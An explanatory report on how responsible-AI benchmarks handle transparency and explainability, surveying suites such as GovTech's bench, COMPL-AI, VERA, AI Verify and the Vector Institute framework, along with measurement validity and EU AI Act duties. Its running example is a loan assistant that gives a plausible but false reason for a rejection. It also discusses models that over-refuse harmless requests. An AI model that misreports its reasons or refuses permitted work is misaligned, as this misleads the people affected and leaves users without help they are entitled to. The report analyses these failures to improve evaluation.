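# Transparency and explainability as dimensions of responsible-AI benchmarks

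## Responsible-AI benchmarks, transparency and explainability

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tests and scoring rules that researchers use to compare systems. The best-known benchmarks measure skill in areas such as mathematics or programming. A responsible-AI benchmark is meant to show how safe, fair and dependable a system is. The systems tested today are mostly large language models, which generate text piece by piece, and the products companies build on them, such as chatbots or assistants that help a bank decide who gets a loan.

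Definitions of responsible AI vary. AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore, lists transparency and explainability as separate principles among its eleven, which also include safety, robustness and fairness. *What is Responsible AI?* (2025), from the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, includes both among its six principles, although the agency's own benchmark scores neither.

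### How a quality becomes a number

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts AI benchmarks with rulers. A ruler measures length directly, but abstract qualities such as safety and fairness have no definite metric, so benchmarks measure them indirectly. A designer has to choose something observable to stand in for the quality, and may choose badly.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and looked for four parts in each: a phenomenon (the quality of interest), a task that represents it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim the designers then make. Their example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

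Measuring how far a model's outputs demean social groups is harder than measuring its arithmetic. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) work through this example in *Position*. "Demeaning" is a broad term, so the designers first have to narrow it. They might choose to cover women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and to look for certain patterns of language, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. Next they need a sample of outputs, written guidelines, and annotators to apply them (linguists, members of the groups, or crowdworkers, who cost less but need more training). The annotators count the patterns in each output, and the designers add up the counts. A colleague might then point out that the patterns leave out common slurs, in which case the total would miss much of what people mean by demeaning text, even though it was added up correctly.

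Adding up the results also involves choices. A plain sum treats a comparison to an animal as exactly as bad as a comparison to an object. Averaging across different qualities hides more, because a system that scores 90 for safety and 10 for fairness gets the same average, 50, as a system that scores 50 for each.

GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench* tests models for refusal, robustness and fairness. To test refusal, it gives each model 50 adversarial prompts across four Singapore-specific settings and uses a language model as a judge to classify the responses. The refusal rate is the share of responses that reject the request or safely redirect it. Robustness is how well a system keeps performing when inputs or conditions become difficult. To test it, the benchmark takes 331 question-and-answer pairs from government policy documents, withholds the material that contains the answer, and checks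 whether the model abstains or gives an unsupported answer. Fairness means that a system does not treat groups of people differently without justification. To test it, the benchmark has each model write testimonials for 3,520 invented student profiles and measures whether the gender and ethnicity implied by a name affect the style or content.

A stricter designer might have made different choices, such as not counting a redirection as a refusal. GovTech's disparity measures also keep only the largest statistically significant effect, so a model with one large disparity scores worse than a model with several moderate ones. The scores can still be useful, but scoring safety and fairness involves debatable choices, just as scoring transparency and explainability would.

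### Two words that people run together

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of AI from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), defines transparency and explainability separately. Its entry for "transparency and auditability" covers disclosing that an AI system is in use and describing its purpose, scope and general functioning, as well as the ability of authorized parties to verify that the system was built and run as intended. Its example is a city that uses a model to prioritize inspections. The city publishes a plain-language account of how the model was trained, documents its data sources, and keeps logs so that internal auditors can replay key decisions.

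The same survey defines explainability as the ability to provide an "understandable, context‑appropriate rationale for system outputs", including the key factors behind a decision. Its example is a fraud detector that shows investigators the main features behind each alert and gives merchants a plain explanation of why it flagged a transaction and what they can do about it.

Transparency is mostly about a system as a whole, and explainability is mostly about a particular output. The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, makes a similar distinction. Its *What goes into an explanation?* separates "process-based" explanations, which cover how an organization governs a system's design and deployment, from "outcome-based" ones, which cover what happened in one decision. Like many people, the ICO uses "explanation" for both.

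Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-FACETS*, complain that writers often reduce transparency to explainability, and they add that transparency is always transparency for someone. An engineer can read the probabilities that a model assigned to each word, but these are opaque to a compliance officer who has to certify that the model does not invent medical claims. Transparency is therefore how much relevant information about a system, its making and its use is available to those who need it. Audits score a narrower part of this, disclosure, which is what a developer publishes. Within a single chapter, Stanford HAI starts from the broad definition but then scores transparency by how much developers disclose.

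Explainability should be defined as the extent to which people can get an understandable and accurate account of why a system produced an output. NIST (2021), the US standards agency, made clarity and accuracy separate principles, one for explanations that individual users can understand and another for explanations that correctly reflect how the system generated its output. Researchers call the second property faithfulness. It is easily confused with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful.

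Some models need little explanation because a person can follow their workings directly. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) calls this property interpretability and gives small decision trees as an example. Language models are far too complex to follow this way, so people rely on secondary methods. One is feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the output. Another common source of explanation is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, though Atakishiyev and colleagues caution against assuming that this text is faithful.

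These definitions serve a practical purpose. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) points out that without a precise account of the concept, it is hard to tell whether a doubtful result comes from bad measurement or from people meaning different things by the same word.

### Disclosures, explanations and understanding

A bank's loan assistant, built on a language model, might reject an applicant. When she asks why, it might reply that her income is too low for the sum she wants, even though it would have approved the same application with a different postcode.

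An auditor could score the developer's disclosures by comparing what it has published about the assistant (training data, test results, known weaknesses, whom to contact for a human review) with a checklist. The developer might score very well, but nothing on the checklist would reveal that the sentence on the applicant's screen is false.

A researcher could instead score the model's explanations. They would find out what drove the decision, for example by changing the postcode and rerunning the application, then compare the result with the stated reason. The income explanation is plausible but unfaithful, so it should score badly.

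One could instead measure what the applicant understands after receiving the explanation, but the result depends heavily on the question. If she is asked to repeat the reason for her rejection, she will answer "my income" and get full marks for comprehension. But if she is asked what would change the decision, she will wrongly predict that a raise would, because she has understood the explanation but misunderstood the system.

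The results can come apart in several ways:

| What happens | Developer's disclosures | Model's explanation | Applicant's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company publishes a full technical report; the assistant cites income | Good | Unfaithful | Poor |
| The company publishes nothing; the assistant names the postcode in plain words | Poor | Faithful and clear | Good |
| The company publishes a full report; the assistant returns sixty accurate attribution numbers | Good | Faithful but unreadable | Poor |
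| The company publishes nothing; the assistant cites income; a consumer group has worked out the postcode effect and told her | Poor | Unfaithful | Good |

The last row is a little contrived, but it matters for benchmark design. A person's understanding may come from somewhere other than the model, so researchers can credit the explanation only by comparing people who saw it with people who did not.

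### Validity and reliability

Validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it claims to measure. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same result. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, borrow a short version from political science: for reliability, "can it be repeated?", and for validity, "is it right?" (Stanford HAI also lists "validity and reliability" as a dimension of responsible AI, but there the words describe a system that performs as its designers intended. In what follows they describe tests.)

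Jacobs and Wallach begin with the example of measuring a person's height. Each ruler reading equals the true height plus some error. If the errors are random and centre on zero, the average of many readings approaches the true height. But if two centimetres are missing from the bottom of the ruler, every reading is two centimetres too high, and averaging more readings does not remove this systematic error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a 2025 paper on AI judges, classes random errors as a problem of reliability and systematic errors as a problem of validity.

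A test can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing. Jacobs and Wallach describe software that US health-care providers used to pick patients for extra care. It was meant to find the people with the greatest need, and it used the cost of their care as a proxy. Costs are on record, and anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same figure. But people with poor access to care have lower costs for the same illness. In one such system, only 18% of the selected patients were Black, a result at odds with what is known about racial disparities in health.

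Poor reliability also causes harm. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical measure of effectiveness one year and 96 the next. A teacher's effectiveness rarely changes that much in a year, so at least one of the scores was probably wrong.

A test of the loan assistant can easily have the same faults. A script that passes any explanation naming a specific reason in fewer than fifty words is perfectly reliable, but it passes the false income sentence every time. Using human raters doesn't necessarily fix this. If they are told to judge whether the explanation sounds convincing, they may agree on every item, but their score will measure plausibility even though it is labeled "explainability". Caban (2026) writes in *Measurement Without Validity* that "agreement on a distorted signal is agreement on distortion", referring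 to raters who all see the same flawed material.

Safety scores are open to the same objection. If a refusal rate covers only harmful requests, a model that refuses everything, including requests for a recipe, scores 100%. That score is a fine measure of how often the model refuses harmful requests, but not of whether the model is a safe and usable product.

No single check establishes validity. Designers can ask whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the quality (content validity), and whether scores correlate with other measures of the same quality (convergent validity), differ enough from measures of different qualities (discriminant validity), and predict related outcomes outside the test (predictive validity). Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is always a matter of degree. Wallach and colleagues add that a test well supported by evidence in one setting needs new evidence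 in another. Benchmark designers in general often neglect to provide such evidence. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

### Measuring agreement between raters

When people or AI judges assign the scores, reliability depends largely on whether different raters agree. The obvious statistic is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters give the same score, but raters sometimes agree by chance. For example, two raters who each pass 90% of items at random will agree about 82% of the time.

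Cohen's kappa, usually written κ, subtracts the luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce. A negative value means the raters agree less often than that.

Suppose two raters each mark the same 100 explanations from the loan assistant as pass or fail. Here are two invented sets of results.

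| | Mostly passes | Evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters pass | 70 | 40 |
| Both raters fail | 10 | 40 |
| Only rater A passes | 10 | 10 |
| Only rater B passes | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.375 | 0.60 |

The raters agree on 80 of the 100 explanations in both columns. In the "mostly passes" column, each rater passes 80 explanations. By chance, both would pass an item with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. In the "evenly split" column, each rater passes 50, chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. Kappa is lower in the "mostly passes" column because raters are more likely to agree by chance when most explanations pass.

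Kappa can be negative even when raters agree on most items. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) includes a case in which two raters both say yes to 90 of 100 items, and each alone says yes to five of the other ten. They agree on 90% of items, but kappa is −0.05.

Statisticians disagree about how much of a defect this is. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* raises the objection that two raters may pass most items because most items deserve to pass, and that kappa does not reflect this expertise. That seems right, but the raters in the −0.05 case never agreed on a failure, so a low number is a fair warning if the purpose is to catch bad explanations or dangerous answers. It is sensible to publish the full table of counts along with both statistics.

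Caban notes that kappa suits exactly two fixed raters who both score every item, and that larger or changing panels need related statistics such as Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. He is also wary of a popular scale that labels kappas above 0.21 "fair" and above 0.41 "moderate", which would put the two invented cases in different classes. The scale comes from behavioural research with human raters and, in his view, has no special authority in AI evaluation.

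Kappa measures agreement, which Shankar and Bangdiwala call reliability when it is between two ordinary raters and validity when it is between a rater and a gold standard. For the loan assistant's explanation, the gold standard would be a record of what caused the rejection. Getting that record requires experimenting on the model, because a rater can't get it from the explanation, however carefully they read it.

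## What existing benchmark suites score and leave out

### GovTech's Responsible AI Bench

GovTech's benchmark, which listed 79 models in August 2026, covers safety, fairness and robustness, three of GovTech's six principles. It has no tests for the other three, which are transparency, explainability, and security and privacy.

To test safety, GovTech sends each model harmful prompts, some of them from web forums in Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English. The model acts as a general chatbot, a physics tutor, a career adviser or a writer of job descriptions. For example, the tutor gets requests for physics that could help someone improvise a weapon, and the writer gets requests for job descriptions that break Singapore's fair-employment guidelines.

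The refusal rates are close together: the average is 87%, a model needs 88% to reach the top third, and 84% puts it in the bottom third. If a model's true refusal rate is 86%, its measured rate on a random sample of 50 prompts has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so chance alone could put it in any third. If GovTech uses 50 prompts for each of the four roles, the standard error is still about 2.5 points. The cut-offs also depend on how other models score. One model had a refusal rate of 89% in both August and GovTech's June run, but it rose from the middle third to the top third because the cut-off fell from 90% to 88%.

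The robustness test also bears on transparency. Its questions cover immigration, pension savings, health insurance and driving theory, according to GovTech's *Responsible AI Benchmark*, an earlier version of the suite. GovTech gives the model either all the reference material minus the answer or passages that a search tool picks out as relevant, and instructs it to cite its source or say "I don't know". If the model answers anyway, an AI judge grades the answer for factual accuracy on a three-level scale. The model therefore earns credit for admitting ignorance, but none for a citation by itself.

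Other designers count similar behavior as transparency, though not consistently. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024), a suite based on the EU's AI Act, puts a model's ability to judge its own certainty under transparency. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), from Canada's Vector Institute, does the same with trustworthy confidence but puts saying "I don't know" under human oversight. Stanford HAI puts both volunteering uncertainty and giving citations under factuality. GovTech therefore measures a little of what others call transparency, but it doesn't test whether a model can explain an answer or what a developer has disclosed.

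GovTech gives no reason for the omission on the benchmark's pages, in its account of the six principles, or in the overview of its *Responsible AI Playbook*, a guide for government developers. That overview does name interpretability as a key concept alongside safety and fairness. GovTech's *Governing AI Responsibly* lists the missing principles among the pillars of AI governance and mentions credit scoring as a case where an organization must be able to say how its system makes decisions. Yet when GovTech matches its own tools to its principles, it assigns them to safety, fairness, robustness and security, and none to explainability or transparency.

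One possible reason is that the benchmark ranks models, whereas GovTech's promises about explanation concern finished services. This guess isn't fully convincing, because the refusal test already puts each model into simulated services, and a tester could ask the simulated career adviser to explain its advice.

### Suites with no test of explainability

*From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sorts 144 papers from a workshop on trustworthy language technology, using categories from two well-known suites. TrustLLM (2024) names eight aspects of trustworthiness, including transparency and accountability, but tests models on only six: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. DecodingTrust (2023), an assessment of OpenAI's GPT models, covers toxicity, stereotypes, fairness, privacy, machine ethics and several kinds of robustness.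 Neither suite tests explainability, so Gupta and colleagues had to add that category.

The category contains 29 papers, almost as many as the 30 on fairness. Nine of the 29 came from 2021 and 2022, only two from 2025, and 13 from 2026, after many researchers had taken up mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal computations. Lack of research interest therefore can't explain why the suites have no test, although a paper that finds a mechanism inside one model doesn't give a benchmark designer a test to run on 79 models.

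One author labeled the papers by hand, and two language models labeled them separately. Cohen's kappa between the author and the two models was 0.74 and 0.65 for explainability, compared with 0.53 and 0.51 for machine ethics and safety. The word "explainability" was therefore not especially vague, though agreeing that a paper is about explainability is much easier than agreeing on whether an explanation is good.

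HELM Safety, a suite from another Stanford group, leaves out the same things. Its five tests cover social bias, self-harm and abuse, harassment and misinformation, hostile conversations, and the trade-off between being helpful and being harmless. The last test can detect a model that refuses too much, which GovTech's refusal rate cannot. According to Stanford HAI, most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 on the suite, so it no longer distinguishes between them well.

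### COMPL-AI and the EU's AI Act

Guldimann and colleagues could not easily leave out explainability, because the AI Act mentions it. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to describe, where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output. Their benchmark suite, COMPL-AI, translates legal requirements like this one into technical requirements and matches them with tests that anyone can run on a language model.

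Guldimann and colleagues found no benchmark to run for explainability. They judged that there were no adequate tools for explaining what a language model generates and, above all, no rigorous tools for measuring how explainable its outputs are. They considered the reasons a model gives when asked too unreliable to use. They also found the Act unclear, because it calls for "appropriate" explainability without specifying how much is enough.

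The suite does test other parts of transparency. To check whether a model discloses that it is an AI, it uses 74 scenarios with yes-or-no questions, some deliberately misleading, and counts how often the model denies being human. It also tests watermarks, which are statistical patterns that let a detector recognize generated text. A good watermark must remain detectable after paraphrasing, and the detector must not flag ordinary writing.

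COMPL-AI also counts general tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding under transparency, because the EU AI Act requires providers to inform customers about a model's capabilities and limitations. Publishing the results would be transparent, but a higher score means only that the model knows more, reasons better or codes better.

The Act also requires that people be able to interpret a high-risk system's output. As a substitute for full interpretability, Guldimann and colleagues measure calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They sort the model's answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

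expected calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose the bank's loan assistant predicts whether 100 applicants will repay. It makes 60 predictions with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right, which is 75%. It makes the other 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right, which is 60%. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09. A perfectly calibrated model would have an error of zero.

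Calibration measures how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, which helps a loan officer decide how far to trust each prediction. It doesn't show why the model gave a particular answer. Even with zero calibration error, a bank's assistant could reject an applicant because of her postcode and give her income as the reason. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses some aspects of interpretability, and they list explainability separately, without a score.

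Two years later the gap was still there. Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, describe a dashboard that the French bank BNP Paribas uses to review language models. It follows COMPL-AI's 18 technical requirements, of which 12 have benchmarks. The team managed to measure part of one more, environmental impact, because a computer can record the energy that each test run consumes. Explainability has no agreed technical definition, in their view, so the dashboard sends it to named human reviewers with a rubric. (RAIL Guard, another suite, leaves its transparency score to an AI judge.)

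The dashboard also scores transparency but leaves it out of its headline number, the "Trust Factor", by default. That number is a weighted average of cyber resilience (35%), toxicity (25%), privacy (20%) and robustness (20%), so a model's record of disclosing that it is an AI does not affect it. Users can change the weights, and Quériaux and colleagues call the number a navigational summary rather than a verdict, but a busy manager may well look at it first.

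The dashboard was built partly because the scores were opaque. In one review, someone asked which tests produced a model's score of 0.50 for disclosing that it was an AI. Answering required searching a 209-line log for the ten responses behind the score. Ten responses is also a very small sample, so the score had a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

### Checking documents with AI Verify

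AI Verify is a checklist for companies rather than a ranking of models, and it relies mostly on documents. For each of its eleven principles, AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* sets out desired outcomes, the steps that lead to them and the evidence a company should have. The company then marks each check "yes", "no" or "not applicable".

To pass the transparency checks, a company needs evidence that it has, for example, a written policy on communicating with consumers, a privacy policy, and a way for outsiders to report harm. It should also tell people that it uses AI, label generated content, and publish information about accuracy, limitations and the history of the training data.

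One check that comes close to explainability requires the company to show that it tells people which factors led to a decision, as in "You are being shown this product because you bought this item." The bank could pass by producing the letter that told the applicant her income was too low, because no one has to test whether the stated factors are the real ones.

AI Verify Foundation's *Where is your organisation on your responsible AI journey* (2024) treats explainability differently for generative AI and for what it calls traditional AI, such as a program that predicts defaults from a table of applicants' details. It recommends the Foundation's software toolkit for testing the explainability, fairness and robustness of traditional models, and lists language-model applications separately. A company can test a traditional model's explainability by calculating how much each input feature contributed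 to the outputs.

The AI Verify Foundation extended its framework to generative AI in May 2025, but the feature-contribution test still applies only to traditional AI. A company that chooses a less explainable generative model has to document why, along with the risks and trade-offs. The Foundation also suggests techniques such as counterfactual prompts, which change part of the input to see how the output changes, but the evidence it asks for is still this documentation. It admits that explaining a particular output of a black-box model may be impossible, and suggests accountability and transparent communication in such cases.

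The feature test would probably reveal the postcode's influence if the bank used a traditional scoring model, but because the bank uses a language model, a memo explaining the choice is enough.

The number of checks also varies widely by dimension. The web version of AI Verify Foundation's checklist has 17 checks for safety and 15 for transparency, but only one for explainability. The PDF version has 13 for transparency and two for explainability. A company can do a lot of work on transparency under this checklist without ever testing an explanation, although more checks don't necessarily mean better measurement.

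### The Vector Institute's eight-part profile

Raza and colleagues score transparency separately, alongside capability, robustness, safety, fairness, governance, oversight and efficiency. They report the eight scores as a profile and set no default weights for combining them. Anyone who needs a single number, for example to decide whether to deploy a system, must declare the weights before scoring and justify them. This makes it harder to choose weights that favor a particular model.

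Raza and colleagues convert each test's result from its own units to a band from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent). For accuracy and similar rates, each band covers 20 percentage points, so 79% earns a 3 and 80% earns a 4. Rates of harm have stricter limits. A model must produce toxic text less than 5% of the time to earn a 4, and it gets a 0 at 40%.

By default, a model earns a 4 if it refuses 85% to 95% of unsafe requests, and the best range for refusing safe requests is 0% to 5%. A model that refuses every unsafe request falls outside the ideal range, although GovTech would give it the highest score. The reason for penalizing a model that refuses the last few harmful requests is unclear, since a separate range already penalizes refusing harmless ones. Raza and colleagues say the thresholds are defaults and may change.

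If no suitable test exists for a dimension, the profile shows "N/A" instead of a zero, so that a lack of measurement doesn't look like failure. There are also three vetoes, which override the normal bands:

- If 40% or more of a benchmark's test items appear in the model's training data, the benchmark's score is void.
- If 20% or more of an AI agent's actions are unsafe, its safety band is 0.
- If an agent asks for confirmation before fewer than 80% of its high-impact actions, its oversight band can be no higher than 1.

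There is no veto for transparency. A system whose explanations are all false could still get a good profile.

The definition of transparency is broad. It covers clear documentation, trustworthy confidence, and the ability to give understandable explanations grounded in evidence. These are quite different qualities, as the loan example shows, and a single band can't tell a reader which of them a system lacks. In practice the problem is worse, because the only transparency test for language models is calibration error. For agents, the framework measures calibration at each step, and for systems that handle images or sound, the calibration of their answers. A check on the completeness of documentation comes under governance. Explanations have no test at all. (There is a "faithfulness rate" under safety, but it measures whether a source document supports the claims in a text.)

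Under the "N/A" rule, a developer can also avoid a low transparency score by withholding information. The standard calibration test requires the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, which some companies don't release. Without them, the calibration result is "N/A" unless the tester asks the model to state its confidence in words instead.

Raza and colleagues have so far only proposed a design, and they call testing it in real deployments an essential next step. Unlike most suites, their framework includes checks on the validity and reliability of its own tests. But data are still needed to show whether a transparency band of 4 predicts anything that users or regulators would recognize as transparency.

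The suites differ most in the last two columns of this table:

| Suite | Safety, robustness and fairness | Transparency | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovTech's bench | Automated tests of all three | No test | No test |
| TrustLLM | Tests of all three | A stated principle, but no test | No test |
| DecodingTrust | Tests of toxicity, robustness and fairness | No test | No test |
| HELM Safety | Tests of safety and social bias | No test | No test |
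| COMPL-AI | Tests of all three | Tests of calibration, admitting to being an AI, and watermarks | A stated requirement, but no test |
| VERA | COMPL-AI's tests | COMPL-AI's tests | Human reviewers with a rubric |
| AI Verify | Document checks, plus technical tests of robustness and fairness for traditional AI | Document checks | Feature-contribution test for traditional AI; documents for generative AI |
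| Vector Institute framework | Tests of all three, converted to bands | Calibration test only, for language models | Part of the definition of transparency, but no test |

### What developers report

Developers rarely publish results even on the responsible-AI tests that exist. For the *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI checked what developers had reported for seven leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Almost all developers gave results on capability benchmarks such as MMLU (general knowledge) and SWE-bench Verified (software engineering).

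A second table covers nine safety and responsible-AI benchmarks, and most of its cells are empty. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the nine, and only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT, which tests how well a model resists attempts to get around its safeguards. These models date from 2025, so the table doesn't show whether reporting has improved for their successors.

None of the nine benchmarks tests transparency or explainability. They include BBQ for fairness, SimpleQA for factual accuracy, several security tests, and MakeMePay, which Stanford HAI uses to measure human autonomy. Even a full table would therefore not have shown whether these models can explain their outputs.

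Stanford HAI cautions that an empty cell doesn't mean a developer ignored the issue. Companies test their models internally but rarely disclose results on benchmarks their competitors also use. Independent evaluators don't supply the missing results, because they mostly measure reasoning, coding, mathematics, and work with images and other media. This is partly because qualities like fairness depend heavily on context. A fairness measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a system that diagnoses patients.

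According to the same report, the standardized data needed to track progress on fairness, privacy and explainability does not exist, even though most of the suites above already test fairness. Adding an explainability test to a benchmark would produce comparable data only if developers also ran the same test and published the results. The data on transparency is a little better, because outside projects such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index score what companies disclose.

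## The arguments for and against including them

Most suites leave out transparency and explainability, and their designers rarely say why. The omission may be an important oversight, or it may be justified because a benchmark can't measure these qualities well.

### Neglect of unscored qualities

Developers work hard on whatever the well-known benchmarks score, and neglecting transparency and explainability would harm the people who depend on AI systems. Supporters therefore argue that benchmarks should score both.

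Guldimann and colleagues accept something close to the premise about developers. When they ran COMPL-AI on 12 language models, almost all of them struggled with fairness and diversity, and the smaller ones generally did poorly on robustness and safety. They thought a disproportionate focus on capabilities was the likely reason, and expected the AI Act to shift some of that effort. However, they didn't test this explanation, and the models struggled with fairness even though researchers had been publishing benchmarks for it for years.

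Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned a tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. But about 59% of the questions came from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam that wasn't designed to test for self-replication. The gaps also don't show that developers neglect these risks, because leading developers were already testing for some of the missing abilities in their own evaluations.

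The best reply to the neglect argument is that developers may work to raise a score without doing much to improve the quality it is meant to measure. Prandi and colleagues point out that OpenAI's training data for GPT-4 included material from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. A developer could likewise raise a transparency score by publishing more pages, or an explainability score by making explanations sound more assured. The neglect argument therefore supports adding a good test, but it also implies that a bad test could misdirect developers' effort.

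### Reasons for contesting a decision

A second case for inclusion starts from the person on the receiving end:

1. People should be able to contest automated decisions that seriously affect them.
2. They can't contest a decision effectively without knowing the actual reasons for it.
3. Some AI systems can supply those reasons and others can't.
4. A benchmark of responsible AI should therefore test whether a system can supply them.

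*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, a federation of more than 40 European consumer organizations, argues that people need to know the reasons for a decision in order to contest it. It quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who says that someone with a right to correct errors needs to see them, and someone with a right against discrimination needs to see which factors went into the decision.

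In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a phone contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When she asked how the firm had reached its result, it refused to explain, partly because it said the method was a trade secret. *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post on the aftermath, recounts that on 27 February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. The word "actually" excludes an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful.

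If a bank rejects a loan applicant because of her postcode, but the assistant tells her that her income was too low, she will appeal with payslips and miss the real problem. If the postcode stands in for ethnicity, she may also never learn that she has grounds for a discrimination claim.

However, even a true explanation may not give an applicant rejected by a bank what she needs. SmarterArticles reports that three researchers in Germany have shown that people can't tell from the most popular explanation methods whether a decision was wrong. The applicant might learn from an attribution number how much her postcode moved the result, but not whether the bank was entitled to use it. A human reviewer who decides the case afresh might help her more. A benchmark score doesn't help her directly, because it measures the average quality of a model's explanations and she needs the reason for her own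 rejection. But it could help the bank avoid buying a model that produces made-up reasons.

### Checking safety and fairness claims

Suppose a developer announces that its model refuses 95% of harmful requests. Outsiders can't judge the claim unless the developer tells them which version it tested, how hard the prompts were and what counted as a refusal. If claims that nobody can check deserve little trust, a responsible-AI benchmark should reward developers for publishing the details needed to check theirs.

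In *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021) found a version of this argument in the first draft of the AI Act. They thought the draft called for explainability partly to help users operate a system correctly and partly to let authorities verify that it met its obligations. The second purpose was the reason for requiring technical documentation, which had to set out the system's general logic.

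Defenders of the existing suites can reply that many tests, including GovTech's, need access to a system but no disclosure about it. The argument for including transparency is much stronger for facts that a system's behavior doesn't reveal, such as whether the training data contained the test questions, or whether the developer ran ten safety tests and published only the three that went well.

Disclosure also helps only if somebody can use it. In *Seeing without Knowing*, the communication scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2018) list ten limits of transparency as a way of holding algorithms to account. Revealing a fault changes little when nobody has the power to act on it. A company can bury an important fact among trivial ones. People can also see inside a system without understanding it, especially when it keeps changing. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining how people, institutions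 and machines work together, instead of looking only inside the algorithm. A checklist of published documents can't do that, so a high disclosure score shows that outsiders have an opportunity to check a company's claims, but not whether anyone has done so.

### What the EU AI Act requires in December 2026

A responsible system should at least be lawful, and the law requires some transparency and some explanation, so a benchmark that claims to cover responsible AI should test for both. How much this legal argument supports depends on what the law requires, and some of the AI Act's requirements are not yet in force. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems.

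| Duty | Who must comply | Start date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document a general-purpose model (Article 53) | Model developers | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then | In force for newer models |
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI (Article 50) | Providers of AI systems | 2 August 2026 | In force |
| Mark generated content so that software can detect it (Article 50) | Providers of generative systems | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | In force |
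| Document a high-risk system and give instructions to the organizations that use it (Articles 11 and 13) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Not yet in force |
| Explain individual decisions (Article 86) | Organizations that use high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | In force on paper, but with doubtful effect |

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. The EU's AI Office could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, according to a law firm's briefing, WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Developers of older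 models have until August 2027 to comply, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

The duties to users under Article 50 are modest. The European Commission says providers must design systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI. Organizations that use AI must also tell people about deepfakes and emotion-recognition tools. These duties do not require a system to explain its answers.

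Article 13 comes closer. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and, when appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. The instructions must also help the organization using the system interpret its output, but they are meant for the bank, not the applicant.

The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out the applicant's own right. A person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the uses of AI listed in the Act's Annex III, except critical infrastructure. The list includes checking whether an individual is creditworthy, so the bank's assistant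 would seem to qualify.

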